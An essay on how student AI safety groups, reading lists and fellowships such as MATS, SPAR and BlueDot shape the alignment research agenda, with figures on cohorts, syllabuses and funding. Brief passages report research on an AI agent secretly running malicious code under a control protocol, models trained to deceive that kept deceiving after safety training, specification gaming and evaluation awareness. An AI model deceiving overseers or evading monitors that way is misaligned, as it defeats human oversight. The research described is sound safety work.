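# How university groups and fellowships steer the alignment research agenda

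## What university groups and fellowships are and how one leads to the next

University AI safety groups are student-run clubs that hold reading groups, talks and sometimes research projects on how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Fellowships are programmes of roughly two to six months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, an established researcher who usually proposes or approves the project. Many people who now work on AI alignment previously took part in one or both. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes security and public policy.

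The organisers of these programmes choose what newcomers read, who supervises them and who gets a place. Those choices give them some influence over the field's research agenda, though it is harder to establish how much. The agenda covers which questions the field works on and how it divides people and money among them.

### The research areas

Work by fellows of MATS, a large full-time alignment fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, illustrates the main areas.

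Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, and mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer them. Two members of MATS's *Winter 2023* cohort helped analyse a small network that solves mazes. The team found eleven internal channels that tracked the goal's location, and they could partly control where the network went by editing those channels. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, especially where it could cause harm. A fellow from MATS's *Summer 2024* cohort worked on RE-Bench, which gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems and compares their scores.

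AI control is the study of how to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. In a project that involved four fellows from MATS's Winter 2025 cohort, an AI agent did system administration while secretly trying to download and run malicious code. The defenders drew extra samples of the agent's actions and used them to decide which to block. This cut the attacks' success rate from 58% to 7%, but reduced an honest agent's performance by 5%. Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. In one such method, debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who lacks the relevant information picks one. In an experiment by two members of MATS's Summer 2023 cohort and their colleagues, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline.

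Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents and rational choice are. It relies least on experiments. At MATS, a stream is a mentor or team of mentors with its own research focus. One stream studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and its mentor judges a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill.

These areas differ widely in size. At the end of its Winter 2026 round, MATS sorted its fellows' posters into 17 on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, 8 on governance and strategy, 6 on evaluations, 6 on the theory of agency and 4 on security. Poster counts are a rough measure, since a poster may represent one fellow or a team of four, and a project on monitoring a model's reasoning could fit more than one category.

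### From reading group to job

Hanna, a hypothetical second-year computer science student, has heard of AI safety but knows little about it. She joins a reading group at her campus AI safety club. A common template for these groups is AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that dates from 2021. Each week for a semester, four to six students do about two and a half hours of reading, then meet with a facilitator for an hour and a half. Hanna needs no background in machine learning. A club that advertises well can draw dozens of participants and run several groups at once.

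By the end she can follow an argument about alignment, but she cannot yet train a model or study its internals. ARENA, a short, intensive course in the engineering skills that alignment research uses, teaches both. Its ninth round ran in person in London from October 5 to November 6, 2026. The first of the five weeks, a review of neural network basics, was optional.

Next she wants a research project that fits around her lectures. SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors for three months, entirely online. Mentees choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. For the previous round, in autumn 2025, it expected to take over 200 mentees for just over 80 projects. At the same ratio, the spring round would have had more than 300 mentees.

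Hanna now has a project to show, so she applies for a full-time fellowship. One such fellowship, MATS, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 round, and its main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. She would see her mentor for at least an hour a week, meet a research manager who helps when the work stalls, hand in a research plan halfway through, and present her results at a closing symposium. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month along with housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. London has smaller fellowships, including Pivotal, which runs for nine weeks with about 25 fellows, and LASR Labs, which runs for thirteen weeks and pays a stipend of £11,000.

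Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has accepted roughly 80% of these applications in recent rounds. The next step is a job, perhaps on the alignment team of an AI company such as Anthropic or at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security.

The semester, the course, the project and the fellowship would take a little under a year if done back to back, much of it part-time. Few people follow that sequence exactly. ARENA lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the places its alumni have gone, so some people do move from the course to a fellowship, but the list doesn't show how many. Others do the programs in a different order. One respondent to a survey of MATS alumni took ARENA after MATS, and would have preferred to do MATS later, when they already had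 the skills.

A club accepts almost anyone who turns up, but MATS reports in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* that it received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, or about 18 for every place. For most students who start in a reading group, as Hanna does, the group is therefore the only stage of the route that will shape their view of the field.

### How the programmes grew

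Before 2021, a student curious about alignment had little to join. People discussed papers and blog posts informally, often inside clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The 2021 reading course gave organisers something they could run without being experts, and at least nine universities ran it in the first half of 2022. About 16 university groups had substantial AI safety activities by the middle of that year, and about 30 by November. Many of these groups were still effective altruism clubs, but organisers began to set up separate ones for alignment, partly because the average computer science student would not connect the name "effective altruism" with computers.

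The big fellowships grew out of the same campuses. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* describes early rounds organised by student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Kairos, a nonprofit that also funds and advises university groups, runs SPAR today. MATS, which then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began in late 2021 as a six-week trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. For the final exercise, he picked a set of existing posts, mostly from an online forum for alignment research, and each participant signed up to explain and extend one of them. This gave him a great deal of control over what newcomers thought about.

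For the second round of MATS, in 2022, SERI advertised six mentors and a longer programme, with four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial with a mentor, and eight weeks of research in Berkeley. The *Summer 2022* cohort ended up with seven mentors, from organisations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit known for theoretical work. MATS became an independent nonprofit in 2024. It had 57 mentors for its *Summer 2025* cohort and 100 a year later.

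| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | – |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | about 40 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 2,210 |

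The programs grew fastest at the end of this period. The two 2026 cohorts in the table had 207 fellows in total, and MATS added another cohort that autumn as part of a move to three fellowships a year. SPAR nearly doubled its projects to just over 80 in autumn 2025, then passed 130 the following spring.

Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors rose fourteen-fold, so the average mentor went from more than four fellows to just over one. Many more people now seem to have a hand in choosing what fellows study, though the number of mentors probably overstates the change. In summer 2026, one "megastream" pooled mentors who shared a single application and often supervised projects together, so the hundred or so mentors did not each have a separate agenda. Some mentors also reach far more fellows than others. Neel Nanda, who leads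 an interpretability stream, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years, as many as the entire summer 2023 cohort.

### Three meanings of steering

When people say that these programmes "steer" alignment research, they may mean that the programmes add people to the field, affect how people are distributed among its existing questions, or change which questions researchers think are worth asking. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

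A made-up example shows the difference between growing the field and changing its priorities. Suppose 400 people work on alignment, 100 of them on interpretability, and a fellowship brings in 100 more who would not otherwise have entered the field. If 25 of the newcomers take up interpretability, the field grows but interpretability's share stays at 25%. If 50 do, its share rises by only five percentage points, to 30%, although the effect builds up if the programme repeats it every six months. If the newcomers would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added nobody, but it may still have changed what they work on.

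Programmes sometimes set out to change how research is divided among topics. For its winter 2024–25 round, MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. This shows that MATS can control its own portfolio, but the field's overall mix could have stayed the same if the people MATS turned away did interpretability elsewhere.

Changing the research questions is rarer than allocating people to existing ones, and harder to plan. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23, later founded a research organisation, Timaeus, and developed an agenda called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network as it trains. No admissions committee could have allocated people to that agenda beforehand, because it did not yet exist. Hoogland returned to MATS as a mentor a year after being a fellow.

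Programmes are also only one of several influences on what the field studies, and in many cases they may be passing on someone else's decision. AI companies are the most obvious other influence. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* round, Anthropic ran a stream that opened with a session where fellows heard pitches for research projects and could pitch their own. Fellows then had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor. People from this stream often go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control. So a company can suggest a research question, supervise the work and then hire the fellow who did it. In such cases the fellowship matters a great deal to the fellow's career but has little to do with the choice of topic.

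Funders have influence even earlier, because they decide which programmes exist. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant list includes $60,000 of general support for the Stanford initiative that started MATS later that year. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is now the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. A programme that depends on a large funder has reason to offer the research that the funder wants.

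New technology also affects what fellows study. Several MATS teams in winter 2026 studied whether a model's written chain of reasoning is a reliable guide to what it is doing. They could hardly have made this a priority before companies released models that reason at length in writing. Someone who saw the topic growing among fellows might mistakenly credit the fellowship.

Biosecurity is harder to interpret. SPAR added it in spring 2026, and MATS opened a biosecurity track that autumn. MATS may have followed SPAR, or both may have responded to the same worry about AI and engineered pathogens, or to the same funders. The two programmes may also have been leading the field. The timing fits all of these explanations.

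## Writing the reading list

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was an informal discussion group. Newcomers often came once, couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. People usually advised beginners to read everything on the online forum for alignment research, or to talk to researchers. Several organisations had published reading guides by then, but few beginners seem to have known about them.

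### From one discussion group to a standard course

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, a doctoral student at Cambridge who had worked on safety at DeepMind, offered to put together a structured introduction. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course behind many reading groups like Hanna's. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.)

Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried the first version of the course between January and March 2021. Ngo led a group of five, and Evan Hubinger, later the first MATS mentor, led the other five. The organisers, from Cambridge's effective altruism group, wanted these ten to be able to lead later rounds.

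Ngo then rewrote much of the list, and the organisers opened the course online that summer. Dewi Erwan, who ran it, expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. The course had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. They met weekly for seven weeks, in groups that the organisers matched by experience, and participants could then do a project.

Other groups soon borrowed the list. An early adaptation, *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, gives the Cambridge organisers "all credit". By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was directing people to Ngo's version. Some groups also copied one another. CAIAC, a student group at Columbia, advertises four sample topics for its introductory programme, *Technical Fellowship*, and Harvard's advert, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, lists the same four in the same order.

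The reading lists are easy to copy because BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the Cambridge course, encourages it and lets anyone use them without asking. Landes (2026) explains the rules in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* and includes a sample advert for an imaginary student club.

### What the organisers' survey can show

Of the 168 people who took the summer 2021 course, 83 filled in a feedback form at the end. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. The organisers reported this as a 10% increase, but it is a rise of about ten percentage points.

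They asked both questions at the end because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment. That is sensible, but someone who has just spent a summer of evenings on a course may remember being less committed beforehand than they were.

If the 85 people who didn't return the form had not changed their minds at all, the average rise for the whole intake would be about five points. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much similar people would have changed their minds by reading on their own. The average respondent recalled already thinking at the start that an AI safety career was more likely than not.

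The Harvard student group, HAIST, surveyed participants at the start and end of its autumn 2022 reading groups. Their average interest in an AI safety career rose from 4.7 to 7.4, but about 40% of participants had dropped out in between. Dropouts can raise the average without anyone changing their mind. If six of ten starters answer 7 and the other four answer 1, the average is 4.6, and it rises to 7 when those four leave. HAIST's organisers acknowledged that selection probably explained part of their result.

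Both groups asked about AI safety careers as a whole, so the answers can't show whether the reading moved people towards one kind of research. The closest evidence is a comment from 2021, in which a participant wrote that without the course they wouldn't have come to see the importance of safety research in OpenAI's style, as opposed to the more theoretical style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The organisers chose this comment from the forms. It is evidence that a reading list can shift someone's view of what to work on, but not of how often that happens.

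### How the list changed

The table compares the version that Ngo published in late 2021 with two later syllabuses. One is *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a reading-group syllabus that keeps several of Ngo's readings. The other is the summer 2026 edition of *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the student group MIT AI Alignment. All three also offer an introduction to machine learning.

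| Week | Ngo, late 2021 | Spring 2025 syllabus | MIT, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Badly specified rewards, human feedback, deception | Trends and timelines |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Goals and how they generalise wrongly | Outer alignment |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solution | Current trajectory and risk stories | Inner alignment |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Mechanistic interpretability | Threat models |
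| 5 | Splitting up hard tasks | AI control | Control and scalable oversight |
| 6 | Interpretability and agent foundations | Scalable oversight | Interpretability and evaluations |
| 7 | Governance | Red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Governance and liability |
| 8 | Projects | Policy, evaluations and careers | Research and careers |

In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups moved all the reading into their meetings, which greatly affected what would fit on the reading list. Participants met for two hours a week for eight weeks, alternating between silent reading and discussion. The organisers thought that people understood the readings better and had livelier discussions, partly because nobody had rushed through the material beforehand.

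This left much less time to read. In most weeks of the 2021 course, the required readings took between 80 minutes and two hours. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024), which uses the newer format, allows about an hour, so an organiser who adds a topic has to remove another. Harvard and MIT cut the projects, the governance week and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from what they do). In its guide for organisers, HAIST also attributes its adaptation to "differences in taste".

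Some material has stayed on the reading lists. All three syllabuses require an article on specification gaming, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. MIT AI Alignment uses the article in *Week 2* to introduce outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right objective. The syllabuses also still cover learning from human feedback and scalable oversight.

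The readings on inner alignment, the problem of whether a system really adopts the objective its developers trained it on, have changed more. In 2021 participants read a theoretical account of how a system might come to pursue a different goal and hide it. MIT AI Alignment's *Week 3* still covers that idea with a video, but the other three required readings report experiments on language models. In one, Anthropic researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception survived safety training. Some participants in 2021 had complained that the readings felt abstract or "philosophical" and asked for more about current machine learning. Ngo could not have included these experiments, which came out in 2024 and 2025.

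AI control is the clearest addition. It was absent in 2021, had its own week in the spring 2025 syllabus, and accounts for two of the four required readings in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 5*. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, is newer. It appears in the course outline for the summer edition of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) but not in the spring edition's. MIT's organisers evidently revise the list between semesters.

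The governance readings have become more concrete. In 2021 the required readings were mostly about why AI governance matters and what researchers in it might do. In 2023 BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* still concentrated on strategy and field-building, and explained that people had done relatively little work on policy. By contrast, MIT AI Alignment's *Week 7* begins with liability law, which determines who pays when an AI system causes harm, then covers computing power and American export controls on chips.

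Other topics have moved to the optional lists. In 2021 everyone read the original proposals for debate and for amplification, a method that trains AI on hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones. MIT now lists both as further reading, although debate still comes up in a required introduction to scalable oversight. MIT AI Alignment's *Week 4* recommends but does not require Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith on why advanced AI might seek power, and students get the basic argument from a short video.

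Agent foundations has been cut the most. In 2021 it had two required readings, which took 55 minutes and made up about half of week 6. According to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, week 7 in early 2023 covered governance by default, with agent foundations as an alternative. BlueDot later removed it. Neither the spring 2025 syllabus nor MIT's current one has a week on it. MIT students might still hear of it at the end of the course, since MIT AI Alignment's *Week 8* includes a survey of active research agendas.

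The case for the cut is reasonable. If advanced AI is coming soon, slow theoretical work has less time to produce useful results, and many beginners would get little from one difficult week. Even a person who wanted to create a separate course on conceptual alignment accepted this argument. But the few students who would have been good at the subject may now finish the course without knowing that it exists.

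Syllabus writers were responsible for only some of these changes. AI control entered the lists after researchers had developed it, so in that case the lists followed the field. The organisers had more of a choice with agent foundations, because the readings still existed and the organisers decided to spend the time on something else.

### What BlueDot teaches now

BlueDot Impact started in 2022, and by February 2026 it was running four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Its *Technical AI Safety* strongly recommends taking the strategy course first and says BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people.

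That order is a significant change from 2021. People who joined Ngo's course had already chosen AI safety, and they spent most of the course on technical alignment. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is for people who haven't decided, and BlueDot promises that they will leave with a view on whether to pursue technical research, governance, biosecurity or "building something new". The readings in *Unit 3* cover AI-assisted coups and bioterrorism alongside the older worry that AI systems might overpower humanity. A student could complete the course and reasonably decide not to work on alignment.

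The technical course is also closer to what AI companies do. A participant's outline of the six-week 2025 version, *Technical AI Safety*, includes evaluations, deceptive behaviour, learning from human feedback and filtering training data.

Groups that copy BlueDot's courses don't necessarily keep up with its changes. TAISI (2025), a Toronto group, used what it called "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course in autumn 2025. The four courses that BlueDot listed the following February did not include that one.

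### Whether to use a shared list

Most new organisers first have to decide whether to write a reading list or copy an existing one. Copying saves a great deal of work, and a shared list helps people talk to each other. The organisers of the Cambridge course say they regularly heard that it had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. A public list is also easier to criticise, because anyone can see what is missing.

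Some people in the field had doubts at the start. They had learned the subject by working through the original papers and forum posts, and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. They may have been partly right, since a person who can find their way through a confusing literature has already shown one of the skills of a researcher. But learning without a list also favors people with plenty of free time, or with the confidence to write to strangers for advice. The worry that a common list makes the field too uniform is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to every later stage of training.

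A sensible compromise is for organisers to borrow most of an existing course and spend the time saved on two or three weeks covering topics they know well. They should at least check when the original was last updated.

### One curator or several

Ngo chose the readings for the 2021 course, with feedback from others. He kept this role after joining OpenAI's governance team, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*. A single curator can revise quickly and make each week build on the last, but that person's judgement also determines which assumptions a beginner will notice.

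This happened with the 2021 list. Ngo made optional an essay on whether people would build AI systems that pursue goals. A participant from the first round pointed out that the required readings for that week all assumed they would. Before the course, this person had thought any superintelligent AI must have such goals, and had learned otherwise only from the readings. Ngo agreed that the question was important but said it was hard to find a good text on it. He then swapped in the Carlsmith report that MIT now lists as optional.

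The correction came from a reader who happened to comment. Organisers can seek out such objections before the course starts by spending half an hour with each of three to five specialists, asking what they would include and why. This works best before the specialists see a draft, because people who see one tend to suggest small repairs.

BlueDot has since made curating a paid job. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* describes specialists who design courses with outside experts, identify what the field lacks, recruit people to fill the gaps and place them in jobs. Working with outside experts brings in more advice than Ngo had in 2021, but the role also gives one employee a say over what people learn, who learns it and where they go next.

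### Arguments for the risk, or critics too

In *Thread*, Clifford asked people who had taken the course for their reflections. Most had enjoyed it, but one wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. Another had hoped for arguments for and against the view that AI threatens human survival, found few, and hadn't changed their mind much as a result. A third worried that some of the approaches were out of date.

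In the 2021 survey, 42% of respondents were more concerned about AI risk after the course, 5% were less concerned and 49% reported no change. These figures are consistent with a reading list that favoured one side, but they would look the same if the arguments for concern were better. The organisers wondered whether they should run a separate programme that weighed the case for and against.

MIT AI Alignment's syllabus now includes more disagreement. *Week 1*, from the spring edition, includes arguments that AI progress will slow down as well as arguments that it will speed up. In *Week 6*, students have to give the best case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. However, the learning objectives for the week on threat models include explaining why certain ideas are central to concerns about advanced AI, but not arguing that those concerns are mistaken.

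So students practise criticising methods more than the reasons for using them. Both matter for choosing research. Someone who doubts that AI systems will develop dangerous goals, but worries about people misusing them, should probably work on different problems from someone with the opposite view. One good sceptical essay in the threat models week, with twenty minutes to discuss it, would help students find out which view they hold.

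### Research areas or open questions

Most syllabuses give each research area its own week. This is easy to teach and gives students an overview of the field. It also suggests that these areas are the right ones, and that each deserves roughly the share of attention it gets.

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* is also organized by topic, over four weeks, but each week comes with key questions for discussion, such as which milestones people should track in AI development. Redwood tells readers that it chose topics partly for their relevance to its own work, so they can easily allow for the slant.

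If one week were about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers, students would have to compare interpretability, evaluations and monitoring as rival answers, and might notice that none of them is good enough. If each had its own week, students would be more likely to ask which area they found most interesting. MIT already does some of this kind of comparison in week 5, which starts from the problem of supervising systems more capable than their overseers and compares scalable oversight with control.

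Discussions of open questions are harder to lead. The facilitators in 2021 who returned a feedback form had, on average, read 68% of the required material and 38% of the optional material before the course, and the organisers classed 11 of the 28 as computer science undergraduates. A facilitator with that background can explain a paper on debate, but will find it much harder to judge whether a student's objection to debate is a familiar mistake or a promising research idea.

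## Running and funding a student group

Organisers make choices that a reading list doesn't show, including how to describe AI safety to strangers, whom to invite, how many applicants to turn away and which members to push towards a fellowship. Groups at Harvard, Stanford, Georgia Tech and the University of British Columbia (UBC) have published accounts of how they made these choices. At least three of the four received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

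### An interesting problem or a looming catastrophe

Students at Harvard founded HAIST in spring 2022 and presented it as a research group. They filled its website and meetings with technical work and said little about existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They hoped that the research would attract new members, and that working on a problem would be healthier than meeting every week to talk about scary things. By the end of the year they counted this approach as a success, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which credits outreach that stressed the technically interesting parts of alignment over its altruistic importance. The group had about 15 active members after three months. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported that it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with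 roughly 50 more students in its introductory programme.

Earlier outreach helped the research pitch, though. Organisers at Harvard had spent the previous semester handing out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and hosting weekly dinners. HAIST's founders then wrote individually to people they already knew were interested, and admitted those who were considering a career in alignment. Most of the first members had heard the argument about catastrophe before anyone showed them a research problem. A new group that copied HAIST's website without hosting similar dinners might attract quite different people.

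Lucy and Josh started UBC AI Safety in their final undergraduate year and describe the experience in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Their leadership team's worries ranged from extinction to autonomous weapons and deepfakes, so they welcomed all of these concerns while stressing the catastrophic ones. Members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to spend more time on present-day harms. The founders now advise groups that want to focus on catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus in the group's culture, and only then expand.

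That is good advice for founders who know what they want the group to be about. But the disagreement at UBC also showed that most of the students who came in response to a fairly open invitation thought other problems deserved more attention. A group that chooses its focus before recruiting will have calmer meetings but will be less likely to hear that objection.

Most organisers seem to favour being open about the subject, within limits. At one workshop, about 15 organisers voted on strategy questions. Nine agreed that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk, and almost nobody disagreed. But eight voted against being as truthful as possible in outreach if that meant sounding gloomy, and three or four voted for it.

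### How wide to cast the net

Stanford's alignment group split from the university's effective altruism club in spring 2022, partly because some members felt that the club had become only about AI. *The Tree of Life*, the alignment group founder's plan for the following school year, starts with mass emails, announcements in lectures and an introductory session with free food and books. Anyone interested leaves a name and email address and joins a reading group. Those who finish it, remain interested and "seem promising" to the organisers become core members. Core members get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly working sessions where they publicly pledge what they will finish, and as much help finding a job as the organisers can give.

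The argument for starting so wide is that a few people may do most of the valuable work, and some of them will go into finance or consulting because nobody told them about alignment. By the plan's estimate, an organiser with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour meetings and run one event. Four organisers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 core members.

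In June 2023, the founder added a note that the group's first year had gone well but "diverged significantly" from some of these plans. The plan shows how an organiser reasoned, but it can't show how well mass outreach works.

Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that Georgia Tech's group received more than 160 applications to its introductory programme in 2024–25. The group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 participants. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of participants become engaged members, so the year probably produced 25 at most. The programme wastes a lot of effort on people who leave, but the group would have almost nobody without it, since more than 90% of its organisers and engaged members came through the programme.

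One response is to admit fewer people. At the organisers' workshop, nine voted for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory programmes and two voted against. UBC's group accepted 32 of 58 applicants in its first term. Turning people away saves facilitators' time, but organisers have little evidence for judging applicants who have only just heard of the subject. They also disagree about what to look for. Nine of the twelve who voted opposed choosing talent over motivation.

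Prerequisites partly determine this choice. AISST, as the Harvard group is now called, says in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* that participants should already know the basics of machine learning, and the programme leaves out governance. Hanna, who cannot yet train a model, might have to prepare first. A politics student would probably, and rightly, look elsewhere.

Georgia Tech's organisers concluded they should spend less on marketing to undergraduates and more on graduate students. They thought a good first-year student needs at least two years to learn the technical skills that industry employers want, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. They also planned workshops for university decision-makers, hoping to move some of Georgia Tech's resources into AI safety.

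An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed in reply. Chicago's group gives very junior students their first research experience, which the organiser thinks can make them ready for a safety organisation about a year sooner. Getting to that point still takes three years or more, so the case for this approach is strongest if transformative AI is at least five years away. The organiser admitted to thinking short timelines less likely than most organisers do, and said they may have looked for arguments that fit that view. Which students a group tries to recruit therefore depends partly on when it expects transformative AI, though groups usually leave that forecast unstated.

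### Getting members into research

The UBC group's founders twice tried to get people in the introductory programme to do a short project. Both attempts were badly timed. The first fell in the mid-term reading break, and a few people expressed interest but nobody did a project. The second fell in the week before final exams, had no mentors, and two people turned up. The founders think they should have made the project compulsory and said so at the start. That would produce more projects, but the group could no longer tell how many students wanted to do one.

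The group's founders had hoped that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to change students' career plans. To check, they asked participants to rate anonymously how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered at the first session and 16 at the last, and the answers differed little. The survey could have missed a modest effect, because there were so few responses and no way to match each person's first and last answers. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced some of those decisions.

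When organisers of Georgia Tech's AI safety group put out a call for researchers in April 2025, more than 30 students responded, but qualified mentors were scarce. For a long time no professor there had been actively interested in AI safety, and remote programmes such as SPAR filled up quickly. The group is now trying out Georgia Tech faculty as mentors, with experienced organisers as research managers. It had six projects under way that summer. Using faculty mentors probably affects what students study more than the syllabus does, because a professor who is new to AI safety will tend to offer projects close to their existing work.

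Harvard's student group, HAIST, steered its members in large part through personal introductions. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, asked several people in the field how they had entered it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes the story of Adam Kaufman, who joined a HAIST reading group and then met Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, at a retreat. Kaufman applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Gabriel Wu recalls that HAIST students "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Wu went on to an interpretability bootcamp, an internship at Redwood and eventually an alignment job at OpenAI.

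Bergal acknowledges choosing these people because their careers had gone well, so their stories can't show how often a student group changes someone's path. They do show how a group can affect the choice of research topic. If Kaufman had met a theorist at that retreat, the next application might have gone to a different kind of mentor. Organisers who want members to see the whole field should therefore choose guests as carefully as readings.

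Some groups now do this kind of steering deliberately. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it calls an outlier year. It advises other groups to look for talent during the introductory programme, have experienced organisers spend a lot of time with the best people, and hold more one-to-one conversations. The danger is that organisers will pick out students who talk like them. They could reduce this risk by offering every participant one conversation before deciding whom to spend more time on. At the Stanford plan's estimate of five meetings per organiser a week, four organisers could see all 64 readers in just over three weeks.

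### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

A student group can be cheap to run. UBC's founders spent most of their Open Philanthropy money on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal. Funding at Harvard was much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 for an office for the student group, HAIST, and a separate $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. Both grants went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit.

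Until July 2025, Open Philanthropy funded organisers directly through its University Organizer Fellowship. It then closed the programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said that it generally prefers to move small grant programmes elsewhere, that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give, and that its view of the groups' value had not changed. Effective altruism groups had already moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

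Kairos merged the funding with its own mentoring scheme to create the Pathfinder Fellowship, and promised similar admission standards and funding levels. A new group gets $500 to start, and its organisers then draft a budget with their mentor's help. Most groups receive a payment card with a spending cap instead of a grant, and some graduate students also get a stipend.

Applicants to the Pathfinder Fellowship must lead a group or plan to found one, and must know enough to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner, according to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Applying takes about an hour. The autumn 2026 application required written answers and recorded replies to two short questions, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026). Staff make most decisions without a call, and they scheduled that round's results for six days after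 the deadline.

The mentors are mostly former organisers with at least a year's experience. They hold three weekly one-hour calls with a new fellow, then meet less often. Experienced organisers who want only funding can apply for a separate support grant.

### The $50 million grant

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, which Kairos (2026) calls one of the funder's largest commitments to building the AI safety field. That is $25 million a year, about a sixth of what Coefficient's whole capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Besides student groups, the money covers SPAR, workshops, a residency for generalists (people who run organisations and projects), an incubator and a database of promising candidates.

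Kairos will have a team dedicated to student groups. It plans to pay regional organisers who each serve several groups, start groups at leading universities, and set up residences where organisers can learn from one another. Its staff had already grown from three in January to 12, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was pursuing too many new directions at once.

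Kairos is investing more in students because it now estimates that its most promising people take five to nine months to become useful, down from one to three years. Georgia Tech's organisers estimated two years for a first-year student, and Chicago's estimated three or more, but they were describing different people. For Pathfinder, Kairos counts roughly the top 30% of participants, all of whom already run or are founding a group. The new figure is therefore a reason to support organisers, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the students in their reading groups become useful.

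The choice of universities has also become more deliberate. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, July 2026) introduced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds. Chin and Rodskog had found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and listed 36 priority institutions without one, including Duke, New York University and small colleges such as Grinnell. The team searches LinkedIn, Reddit, chat servers and its own contacts for possible founders. In a short call, it judges their commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. It then helps them find co-organisers, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. It may also supply outside organisers for especially promising groups.

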